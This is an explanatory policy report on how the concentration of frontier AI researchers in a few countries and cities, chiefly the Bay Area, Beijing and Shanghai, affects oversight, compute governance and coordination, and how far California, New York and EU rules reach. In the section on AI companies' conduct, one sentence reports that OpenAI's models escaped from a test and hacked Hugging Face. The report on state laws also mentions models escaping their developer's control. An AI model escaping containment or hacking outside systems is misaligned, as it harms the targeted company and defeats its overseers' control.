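# Does the geographic concentration of frontier AI expertise make AI easier or harder to govern?

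## Where frontier AI experts work and what governing them involves

Most of the people who can build the most capable AI systems work in the United States and China, mainly in a few cities. Governments, companies and scholars disagree about whether this concentration makes AI easier or harder to govern, meaning to steer through laws, agreements and institutions.

One argument that concentration makes AI easier to govern is that if nearly all frontier experts live under two governments, those governments can regulate most of the field between them. Inspectors would have few buildings to visit, and negotiators would have few parties to satisfy. Companies would also find it hard to leave a strict regulator's jurisdiction, because the colleagues and investors they depend on would stay behind.

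One argument that concentration makes AI harder to govern is that the two governments best placed to restrain the industry also gain the most from it, in economic growth and military strength. Each sees the other as its main rival and may leave its powers unused for fear of falling behind. All other states share the risk but have no say in the decision.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different things, a government's ability to act and its willingness to do so. A lot depends on which is scarcer. Some writers start from the concentration of AI and still call for more international institutions. In *AI Innovation Concentration and the Governance Challenge*, Lippoldt (2024) screened the companies that spend the most on research and the most valuable start-ups, and found that the leading AI firms were concentrated in a few places. He called for a designated world body to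 coordinate regulators because he feared that badly aligned national rules would slow the spread of useful technology.

### Expertise and four locations

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Frontier expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to do this. Some of it is in published articles and code, and a growing part is now in AI systems themselves. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and which passes mainly through practice and personal contact. For example, an engineer who has overseen several large training runs may notice early that a new one is going wrong, and fix it, without being able to state the rule she followed. Tacit knowledge is a large part of why location matters, because people elsewhere cannot acquire it just by reading a manual.

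Ask where a frontier AI system "is", though, and there are four reasonable answers, which need not agree.

The locations that matter for governing an AI company include where its researchers work and where it has its headquarters. The headquarters largely determines which courts and ministries can give orders to the company's directors, but a company can be incorporated in one jurisdiction and have its main offices in another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a Delaware corporation with its principal offices in San Francisco, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in preparation for selling shares to the public.

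Data centres, which house the chips that train and run AI models, can be a continent away from the people who use them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. These counts don't reflect the size of each centre, so China's low figure is weak evidence about its computing power.

The last element is the model weights, the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. Weights are stored as a file, so anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file moves the model without moving any people. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets customers send queries to a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The next most common practice was to publish the weights for anyone to download and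 modify, after which the model is no longer tied to a particular location.

Google DeepMind is the hard case because many of its researchers work in London, while its parent company is run from California. It began as a British start-up, and Google bought it in 2014, but its headquarters are still in London. The parent owns data centres in many countries, and its engineers can keep the model weights in any of them. A British regulator can enter the London offices and question the people there, but it has much less power over the parent, which could continue a forbidden project with its Californian staff. An American regulator can reach the parent, but some of the people it most wanted to question would be on another continent.

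The same problem affects statistics. When Stanford HAI counts notable models by organisation, it lists DeepMind's work under Google. When it counts them by country, it credits Britain with only one in 2025, although its stated rule assigns a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based. One model seems too few given the size of DeepMind's London operation, unless Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's authors as staff of an American institution. Counting people by where they work would keep the London staff in Britain's total.

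A host state is one where frontier developers have their headquarters and most of their researchers. The United States and China qualify. Britain has frontier researchers, but the company that controls their lab is based elsewhere, so Britain has some power over the researchers but little over the company.

### Three tasks

"Governing AI" covers several jobs, and the four locations matter to them in different degrees.

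Oversight of developers means that a public authority can find out what a company is building and how well its precautions work, and can make it change course. The usual tools are reporting duties, audits, inspections and licences. The locations of the researchers and the headquarters matter most for oversight, because the records and the people who can explain them are there. Proximity also helps an authority hire staff who understand a training run, since it has to recruit from the same small pool as the developers, and that pool is mostly in the same few cities.

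Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. It depends little on where researchers work. According to Stanford HAI, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, and Taiwan is not a host state for frontier AI experts. The concentration of expertise and the concentration of compute could change independently. Researchers could disperse while the chips still came from one foundry, or the reverse. People often conflate the two because the United States is strong in both.

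Coordination means that rivals accept a limit on condition that the others do too. Firms could agree to a common safety test, or promise to hold back a model until outsiders have examined it. States could sign a treaty or agree to something looser. The number of parties and the balance between them both matter, since a party that is far ahead or far behind has different reasons to sign from one that is level. Firms in one city, unlike states, also have staff who know each other and change employers, which may make promises easier to check.

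A finding about where researchers live therefore bears directly on oversight, somewhat less directly on coordination, and only loosely on compute governance.

### Counting researchers by country

The most thorough recent count is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment. They started with the 25,677 authors of the 5,823 papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective conferences in machine learning, and traced 10,280 of them from first degree to current employer. The career histories came from researchers' self-reported profiles on OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI coding tools processed the data and people checked the output. The study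 defines a researcher's "origin" as the country where they earned their first degree, regardless of citizenship.

The Korean daily 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026) reports that China employed 4,174 of the traced authors and the United States 3,514, followed by Europe with 706, South Korea with 487, the United Kingdom with 312 and Singapore with 271. Three years earlier, the United States ranked first and China second. For 2022, the study draws on its predecessor, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares for both years to one decimal place, and the rest of the table is derived from them.

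| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| The two together | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Effective number of jurisdictions, rest of the world as ten equal countries | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, rest of the world as one country | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| The same, for the United States and China alone | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of jurisdictions, a standard measure of concentration, is 1/Σs², where s is each country's share of researchers. It would be 4 if four countries each had a quarter of the researchers, and close to 1 if one country had nearly all of them. In 2025, two countries had 34.2% and 40.6% of researchers, and the result depends on how the remaining quarter is divided among other countries. If ten countries split it equally, the sum is 0.342² + 0.406² + 10 × 0.0252², or about 0.288, and its inverse is about 3.5. The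 same method gives 3.4 for 2022. Treating the rest of the world as one country lowers both figures, but they still differ by about 0.1. The known 2025 shares for Europe, South Korea, Britain and Singapore give about 3.4, so assuming ten equal countries changes the result little.

By this measure, the world's elite researchers were about as concentrated in 2025 as in 2022. Two governments acting together could reach three quarters of them in either year. But the United States can reach fewer alone, since a law that bound every researcher on American soil would have covered 46% of this group in 2022 and would cover 34% now. The clear gap between the two leading countries has also nearly closed, which matters if close rivals race harder.

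China's gain has two sources of roughly equal size. More of the authors took their first degree there (57.4%, up from 46.3% in 2022), and more of those graduates stayed to work (68.7%, up from 56.6%). The first change alone would have raised China's share by about 6 points, and the second alone by somewhat under 6. Almost all the rest of the 13.5-point rise comes from the two changes combined. Foreign recruits contributed very little. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, but only 118 of the 4,174 researchers in China had a first degree from elsewhere.

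The flows still favour the United States. It kept 88.7% of the researchers who took their first degree there, the highest rate anywhere, ahead of South Korea at 77.2%, China at 68.7% and Europe at 60.1%. It took in 2,300 researchers from abroad and lost 155, while China took in 118 and lost 1,847. For every American-educated researcher in China there were 30 Chinese-educated ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The American sample includes about 1,250 researchers with Chinese first degrees, slightly more than the 1,214 with American ones. Much of the expertise subject to American law is therefore in the country because people chose to move there. Ma and Yang think fewer now do so because of tighter American visa rules and better job prospects in China.

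The claim that China is ahead deserves more caution than the claim that two countries dominate. Only 40% of the authors were traced, and they are not a random sample because they are the ones with full histories on OpenReview. The 2022 edition used a random sample, but a much smaller one. China leads by 660 people, and an American lead of a little over 4 percentage points among the 15,397 untraced authors would cancel that. The two countries' joint share would fall below 60% only if they employed no more than about half of the untraced authors.

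The United States' share of NeurIPS authors can fall without American researchers leaving. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about 60% while their share fell by a quarter.

### What conference papers miss

NeurIPS authors do good machine-learning research and publish it, but most have never worked for a frontier developer. A frontier developer's engineers may not visibly do research or publish. Nine of the top ten institutions in the Carnegie ranking for 2025 are universities, with Peking University first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third. Google, first in 2022, is now seventh and the only company left in the top ten. By contrast, Stanford HAI, using a list that the research group Epoch AI curates, attributes 87 of the notable models of 2025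 to industry and one to academia.

Google's slide, and the American decline with it, may be partly due to companies publishing less of their research. The most capable models are now also the least transparent, and developers that withhold parameter counts and training code have little reason to publish their best methods at conferences. In the Carnegie figures, a researcher who left the United States looks the same as one who stayed and stopped publishing.

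Frontier AI staff and conference authors may also differ in where they studied. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites an analysis by *The Economist* which found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, about 36% had a Chinese first degree. This gap would be surprising if conference authors were representative of frontier staff. Companies vary, however. The same article mentions a leaked list on which half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

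Two other head counts also do not isolate the people who could train a frontier model. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States and says the country has more AI talent than any other, but the data behind that claim exclude China. The sixteenfold difference between the two American figures largely reflects different definitions of who counts.

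Model output is a better guide than conference authorship to where frontier experts work, though still a rough one. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5, with one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. If those seven places are treated as the whole, the effective number of jurisdictions is 2.3, compared with about 3.5 for conference authors. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, made 42 of the year's 95 models. Frontier development is probably even more concentrated, because "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" and Epoch AI also includes models for historical significance or high citation rates. The frontier also looks more American than the count of conference authors suggests.

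### Cities

AI expertise is also concentrated within each country, and again the concentration is greater when the measure is closer to the frontier. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper at the same NeurIPS meeting and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs that increasingly shape research.

CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026) has the newest US figures by metropolitan area, which the commercial property firm compiled from LinkedIn profiles in June 2026. Four areas, the San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington, D.C., have 37% of the country's technology workers with AI skills. This clustering is fairly mild because CBRE defines AI skills broadly. Most of the 751,000 such workers it counts in the United States and Canada apply AI in banks, consultancies and software firms and will never train a large model. Investment is far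 more concentrated. The Bay Area alone has taken 80% of American venture capital for AI since 2020. According to Gil (2026), in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, companies within an hour's radius there account for about 91% of the global market value of generative AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars.

Gil is an investor, and his measure favors the region. It depends heavily on a few very large valuations, does not directly measure where staff work, and omits public companies. But leaving out Google does not weaken the case for the Bay Area, because Google has its headquarters there, as do OpenAI and Anthropic. Older data also support that case. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* reports that ten metropolitan areas had over 60% of American generative AI job postings in the year to July 2023, and that the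 Bay Area had nearly a quarter.

Most of the leading American AI developers are in California, so the state's legislature can write rules for them without waiting for Congress, at least until federal law overrides those rules.

In China, research is spread more widely than money. Strong institutes operate well inland, according to AI World, a project that maps the industry, while investment in 2025 went mainly to Beijing ($4.4 billion), followed by Shanghai ($1.1 billion) and Shenzhen ($1 billion). The Beijing government's *2026 Forbes China AI Tech Enterprise Top 50 Selection* (2026) lists 50 companies, 21 of them in the capital. Investment totals can miss research funded in other ways. Alibaba, which made 11 notable models in 2025, can fund research from its other businesses, and DeepSeek, whose researchers trained almost entirely in China, grew out of a hedge fund. Both are based in Hangzhou,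 which is not among the top three cities for investment.

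## Why experts gather in a few places and when they would leave

The San Francisco Bay Area is an expensive place to hire engineers and rent offices, yet the leading American AI developers stay there. Their reasons matter to a regulator because the more a company gains from its location, the more regulation it will tolerate before moving.

### What firms gain from their neighbours

The economist Alfred Marshall described three such gains in 1890, and later economists have kept his list under the names sharing, matching and learning.

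Firms in a cluster share suppliers that no single firm could keep in business. For AI developers, the most important are probably venture capitalists. A cluster also makes it easier to match workers with jobs. A company that needs somebody who has overseen a large training run can find one nearby, and an engineer whose start-up fails can find another employer without moving house. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, points out that this security saves employers money, because workers ask for less extra pay to cover the risk of losing their jobs. Employers and workers attract each other, so a cluster tends to grow once it has started.

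Firms stay near each other because it helps them learn from one another, even though anyone can download a research paper the day it appears. Gilson argues this is because tacit knowledge passes between firms mostly when their staff talk to each other or change jobs.

These gains explain why firms want to be close together, but not why they are in California. Small early events can determine where a cluster forms. One such event was when Frederick Terman, an engineering dean at Stanford, brought electronics companies onto university land and their engineers into its graduate programmes. The firms might have done equally well together somewhere else, and a cluster that re-formed in another place could be just as stable.

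### How much the neighbours are worth

American inventors are even more geographically concentrated than AI workers. The ten largest clusters hold 69% of the country's inventors in computer science and 77% of those in semiconductors, according to Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*. Moretti used patents to track 109,846 inventors and compared each inventor's output before and after a move, because the best inventors may choose the biggest clusters, which would make a comparison between cities misleading. Inventors who moved to a city with more people in their own field produced more patents, and better ones. Doubling the size of a cluster raises an inventor's output by about 5%, and a cluster ten times as large raises it by about 17% (an elasticity of about 0.07).

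People who move to a cluster may be people whose careers were about to improve anyway. Moretti's study of Rochester, New York, avoids this problem by following inventors who stayed put while their cluster shrank. Kodak, which was based there, declined after 1996 as digital cameras replaced film, and the city's high-tech cluster roughly halved. Moretti looked at inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography, and so had no direct reason to become less productive. Their output fell by about a fifth compared with that of inventors in other cities.

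That is much more than an elasticity of 0.07 would predict, since halving a cluster should then reduce its inventors' productivity by about 5%. Kodak's decline may have hurt Rochester in other ways, for instance by driving off investors. Clusters may also lose value faster when they shrink than they gain it when they grow. If so, a government that drove out a large employer would do more damage to the cluster than the elasticity predicts.

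Moretti's figures don't show how the knowledge travels. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone location data to estimate how often workers from different Silicon Valley firms were in the same place at the same time, and compared this with how often those firms cited each other's patents. Firms arrange meetings with people they already want to learn from, so a correlation alone would be weak evidence that meetings spread knowledge. The researchers therefore predicted contact between two firms from contact between their next-door neighbours, counting only neighbours in unrelated industries. If staff from a toy maker beside firm A often cross paths with staff from a drug company beside firm B, local cafés and commuter routes probably bring A's and B's engineers together too. They estimated that removing a quarter of all face-to-face meetings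 would cut citations by about 8%, and that if a quarter of office workers stayed at home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by about 5%.

Both studies count patents, which leave out tacit knowledge, so the figures may understate how much proximity helps an AI company. But the phone data are from 2016 and 2017, before remote work became common, and engineers may since have found other ways to learn from each other.

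### Silicon Valley and Route 128

Two clusters can start with similar advantages and grow at very different rates. AnnaLee Saxenian's 1994 book *Regional Advantage* compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. In 1965 Route 128 had about three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley had about 15% more than Route 128, and over the next fifteen years it created three times as many new technology jobs.

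Saxenian attributed the difference between Silicon Valley and Boston to business culture. Silicon Valley's electronics firms lost more than 35% of their employees a year in the 1970s, and the engineers who left took what they knew to a competitor or started their own company. Boston's firms expected people to stay for their whole careers and kept more of their production in-house, so less knowledge spread to other firms.

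Gilson thinks the law came first and the culture followed. A non-compete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor, or start one, for some time after leaving. Massachusetts courts enforced these agreements. California courts did not, because of a rule the state had adopted in the 1870s while sorting out a mixture of Spanish, Mexican and English law. The rule solved a problem that firms could not easily have solved themselves, because every firm benefits when its neighbours' engineers are free to move but would prefer to stop its own from leaving.

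Critics consider this explanation too simple. Federal courts sometimes upheld narrow non-competes in California until the state's supreme court ruled them out in 2008. Californian employers could also sue over trade secrets, or pay staff in shares that they would forfeit by leaving early. Engineers around Boston changed jobs frequently too. And Silicon Valley pulled ahead as personal computers displaced the minicomputers that Boston's firms made, which would have hurt Boston under any employment law.

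The statistics don't settle this debate. The Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced* reports that a man in California's computer industry is 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. The state's rule on non-competes covers both groups, so it cannot explain the gap alone. April Franco and Matthew Mitchell have a model in which Gilson and his critics could each be partly right. As Xconomy's *Non-Competes Could Explain Rise and Fall of Boston’s Route 128* describes it, non-competes may help a young industry grow and then hold it back once it has matured.

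Gilson himself doubts that other regions could reproduce Silicon Valley by copying its law. But whatever the rule did for the Valley's rise, it now makes leaving harder. If an AI developer moved out of California, employees who preferred to stay could join nearby rivals, and the developer could not use a non-compete to stop them.

### When a firm stays

The extra value that a firm gets from being in a cluster, and would lose by leaving, is its agglomeration rent. Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, worked out what this rent means for taxation. Standard theory held that when capital can move freely, governments undercut each other until taxes are too low. Baldwin and Krugman instead modelled two countries in which all the mobile industry has already gathered in one, the core. Let Ω be what a firm earns in the core divided by what it would earn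 if it moved alone to the other country, before tax and after allowing for the cost of living. With a tax rate of t in the core and t* in the other country, the firm is indifferent between staying and leaving when

(1 − t*) = Ω(1 − t)

If Ω is 1, location makes no difference, and the core can't charge more than the other country. If Ω is above 1, the core can charge more and still keep its industry.

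European history fits this better than it fits a race to the bottom. Between 1965 and 2000 trade barriers fell steadily, but corporate tax revenue in Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries stayed between 7% and 10% of GDP. It remained higher than in Greece, Portugal, Spain and Ireland. The gap later narrowed, mostly because revenue rose in those four.

The model is about tax, but a costly rule should affect a firm's decision in much the same way, so the tax rate can be replaced with c, the share of earnings a company spends on complying with local rules. Suppose an AI developer would earn $10 billion a year in the Bay Area before compliance costs, and $8 billion if it moved alone to another city, even with cheaper staff and offices there. Its agglomeration rent is then $2 billion and Ω is 1.25. If the other city's rules would cost it 2% of its earnings, or $160 million, the developer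 stays as long as 1.25 × (1 − c) is at least 0.98, so c can be as high as 21.6%. California's rules could therefore cost the developer up to $2.16 billion a year, $2 billion more than the other city's, before it would gain by leaving. In a city with no cluster, any rules costlier than those elsewhere would give firms a reason to leave.

An Ω of 1.25 may be too high. If a developer's earnings rose in line with Moretti's estimate of inventors' output, a cluster ten times as large would give an Ω of about 1.17, and the limit would drop to around 16% of earnings. Bay Area staff and landlords also take part of the gain through higher pay and rents. But moving is disruptive, and a frontier developer that fell several months behind its rivals could lose far more than 17% of its earnings.

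Duties to test models, publish safety plans and report accidents would have to be extraordinarily expensive to reach even the 16% threshold. A ban on training more capable models could reach it in the first year if competitors elsewhere kept training them.

California and the federal government both regulate the Bay Area, so companies pay for both sets of rules out of the same extra profit they earn from being there. The federal government can be stricter than California before it drives companies out, because they would have to go abroad to escape its rules, and fewer of their staff would follow. To escape California's rules, a company can move to Seattle or New York, which already have many engineers with AI skills.

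What other governments do also affects how strict the core can be. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, the core keeps its tax just low enough to deter the other country from undercutting it and capturing the industry. A minimum tax set slightly below the other country's current rate prevents that undercutting, so the core can raise its rate and the other country loses nothing. A common rate halfway between the two countries' rates leaves both governments worse off. If regulation works similarly, a modest international minimum standard would give the host of an AI cluster more freedom to be strict than identical rules everywhere would.

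### Where the protection runs out

The stay-or-leave condition describes a company deciding whether to move everything, but companies more often decide where to put their next few hundred people.

*Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* (Giroud, Liu and Mueller, 2024) found that 80.7% of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in another cluster. When a firm has inventors in a large cluster, its distant sites become more productive too, and the benefit does not fade with distance. Having a plant in the large cluster but no inventors there brings no such benefit. The paper suggests that inventors pick up knowledge from others nearby and pass it on within the firm by ordinary means such as email and video calls. Moving a site from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the strength of its connections to other clusters would raise its inventors' productivity by 8.2%.

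An AI developer could therefore keep a research office in San Francisco, learn much from its neighbours, and do most of its hiring in Austin or Toronto. Its agglomeration rent would keep that office in San Francisco but do little to keep the rest of the company there. If Californian rules became too costly, the first sign might be that local staff numbers stopped growing, years before any company announced a departure. The rules might still apply to the new offices, because a law can also cover everyone who sells in the state.

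Data centre operators have even less reason to stay. They need electricity, land and cooling, and they gain little from having another AI company next door, so Ω is close to 1 for a data centre. The AI developer xAI built its first large training site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, although its offices were in the Bay Area. Costly local rules on data centres would lead operators to build new ones elsewhere long before similar costs led researchers to move.

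The rent is also less secure than it appears in the example, because it lasts only while the other firms stay. Suppose California's rules cost each developer $1.5 billion a year more than the rules elsewhere. A developer that left on its own would lose out, giving up $2 billion to save $1.5 billion. But if all the developers moved to the same city, they would keep most of the rent, and each would save up to $1.5 billion a year once it had paid for the move. Three or four frontier developers could conceivably organise this, though thousands of small firms could not. One large departure might also convince the others that the cluster was finished. Stanford, Berkeley and many of the investors would stay behind, which makes a joint move less attractive. Still, Baldwin and Krugman warn that an exit may be irreversible, because it destroys the advantages that had kept firms in place. A government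 whose rules drove the companies out might therefore not get them back by repealing those rules.

Agglomeration rents can also shrink over time. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, they vanish when trade becomes so easy that distance no longer matters. Gilson describes a similar decline within industries. Firms cluster while a technology is new and depends on tacit knowledge, then spread to cheaper places once production becomes routine, as chip manufacturers did when they moved work out of Silicon Valley. The best jobs may not move, however. *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023) cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on 29 new technologies, including AI, in which lower-skilled work gradually spread while the most valuable work stayed in the places that had pioneered it. If this pattern holds, California would keep the researchers it most wants to oversee, but perhaps a falling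 share of the industry.

### What AI companies have done

It is easier to find warnings that AI experts or companies will leave a place than examples of them leaving. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. It argued that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so this prediction was not tested. In 2025, while California's attorney general was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure itself, the press reported that its executives had discussed moving out of the state. The company denied planning to move, and that October the attorney general announced that the company had committed to stay.

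A firm can threaten to leave without having worked out whether it would gain from leaving. *David Ellison Threatens to Move Paramount Out of California* (Knapp, 2026) reports that Paramount's chief executive told senior staff he was prepared to leave if state attorneys general would not negotiate. Film-making in Los Angeles is also a famous cluster, so a large agglomeration rent evidently does not prevent such threats. Even empty threats may be effective, particularly in California, where the state budget depends on the proceeds of AI shares (Walters, 2026, *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*).

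California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. More than a year later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in the Bay Area. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked the state to strengthen the law after its own models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two months later, Anthropic told the governor that California should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

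Companies about to leave would be unlikely to ask for this. But OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and SB 53 is a weak test of the theory because complying costs little. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, far below any plausible agglomeration rent. Anthropic's proposal would be a much better test if the state adopted it, because a court order against a new model could cost its developer a large part of a year's earnings.

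The best-known partial departure was by Tesla, a carmaker that also develops AI for driving. It moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, and two years later it opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. The company could move its official headquarters fairly easily, but it still wanted engineers in Silicon Valley.

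## How far the law of the host jurisdiction reaches

A company can have several legal ties to one place, and moving its headquarters ends only one of them. After Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas, its engineers in Palo Alto still worked under California employment law, and the cars it sold in California still had to meet the state's standards.

Lawmakers need a tie, or hook, between an AI company and their jurisdiction to apply a rule to that company. A development hook covers models designed or trained in the jurisdiction. A headquarters hook covers companies with their main offices or legal home there. A sales hook covers models that customers there use, wherever the developer is.

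Laws that apply to companies because they develop AI or have their headquarters in a jurisdiction depend on concentrated expertise, since a state with no frontier developers has nobody to apply them to. Any jurisdiction with enough customers can regulate companies that sell there. Hosting the developers therefore matters legally only if it lets a government do something that it could not do by threatening to close its market.

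### What a market can do without any developers

A large market's rules can spread to other jurisdictions. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson takes an example from the political scientist David Vogel. In 1970 Congress let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Twenty years later Congress tightened the national limits to California's level, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt the even stricter limits California had set by then. Vogel called this spread of stricter rules the California effect.

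The law professor Anu Bradford described the same pattern in European Union rules and named it the Brussels effect. Other governments sometimes copy an EU rule, and companies sometimes apply it everywhere voluntarily because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Bradford gives five conditions for companies to do this: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, a preference for strict rules, a regulated target that cannot escape the rules by moving, and a product that is costly to split into versions.

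*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied a version of this theory to the EU's AI Act while the Act was still a proposal. Frontier AI meets most of the theory's conditions, some more fully than others.

Europe's market is large enough that a developer leaving it would lose many customers to its rivals. The EU and the United States together made up more than half of the world's spending on AI. Companies can still withhold individual products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

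The EU also has a regulator with real powers, the European Commission's AI Office. EU rules are strict, but less uniformly so than when Siegmann and Anderljung wrote. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began on time.

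Moving a training run from Nevada to Norway does not let a developer escape a law that applies to sales in Europe, because its European customers stay where they are.

The cost of splitting the product is the least certain condition. Siegmann and Anderljung reduce the company's choice to a comparison of profits outside the EU. Once a company has paid to make a compliant version for Europe, it will sell that version everywhere if

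R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is what the compliant version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant there. R₂ and V₂ are the corresponding amounts for a separate, non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of making that separate version meet other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

Ignoring V and F, suppose a developer earns $10 billion outside Europe and would lose 2% of it ($200 million) by selling the compliant version there. If the European rule affects training from the start, a second version might need its own $1 billion training run, so the developer will sell only one. If the rule only requires a filter that engineers add at the end, a second version might cost an extra $20 million, so customers outside Europe will get the model without the filter.

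Siegmann and Anderljung call a difference that arises at the start of development "early forking". They judged a Brussels effect likely for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether the final rules would require early forking. Experience with the EU's data protection law suggests that such effects are real but partial. They cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave Americans both the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere. They also expected less effect on China, because its largest technology companies mostly sold at home or already made separate versions for foreign markets. That weakens the case for relying on European rules to govern the whole frontier, because China is one of the two host states.

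None of Bradford's conditions depends on where the developer is. If every AI researcher in California moved to New York, California would still have its customers and regulators, and could set rules for selling to Californians much as before.

### Josephson's three targets

Josephson, writing in 2022, asked which kinds of Californian AI rule companies would follow outside the state. He considered three targets.

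A rule on training data might require certain safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. Josephson thought it about 80% likely that companies would apply such a rule everywhere. Developers train on text from much of the internet, and they cannot reliably pick out what 39 million Californians wrote. Data also enters at the start of development, so building a second version would be expensive. California already had a privacy agency, which voters created in 2020.

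He put the chance at only about 20% for a rule that applied above a certain amount of training computation. He found no public demand for such a rule. He also thought companies could get around it cheaply, because developers save snapshots of a model during training and could sell Californians a snapshot from before the model crossed the threshold.

His estimate for a Californian copy of the EU's AI Act returned to about 80%. He largely accepted Siegmann and Anderljung's reasons, and added that two large markets with similar rules would reinforce each other.

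These figures are one person's judgement, and the low one now looks too low. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws for frontier developers, and California's and New York's apply above a computation threshold. The snapshot trick would not work against California's law, which covers any company that has trained a model above the threshold, whichever model it sells to Californians. Josephson's estimate also does not reflect a weakness in the data rule. The rule would give California a claim on nearly every developer in the world, but the state could enforce it only against developers with an office, a bank account or a market that it could threaten.

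Josephson expected a rule for models "built in California" to fail because companies would build them elsewhere. He was surely right about training runs. Even in 2022, Google listed no data centres in California, but two in Nevada and one in Oregon. He also thought OpenAI would leave San Francisco if moving cost less than complying. That is true by definition, but agglomeration rent makes the condition hard to meet for a company's researchers. A rule that covers models developed in the state is much harder to avoid if it depends on where the researchers work than if it depends on where the chips are.

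### What California, New York and the EU require

AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text of California's SB 53 in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate has published the final text of New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the European Commission's new powers.

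| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Training computation | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ |
| Hook in the text | None | Development, deployment or operation in New York, even in part | Supply to the EU market |
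| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Regulator's access to the model | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The California and New York laws are similar. Each requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New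 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws have identical requirements for these plans and for release reports.

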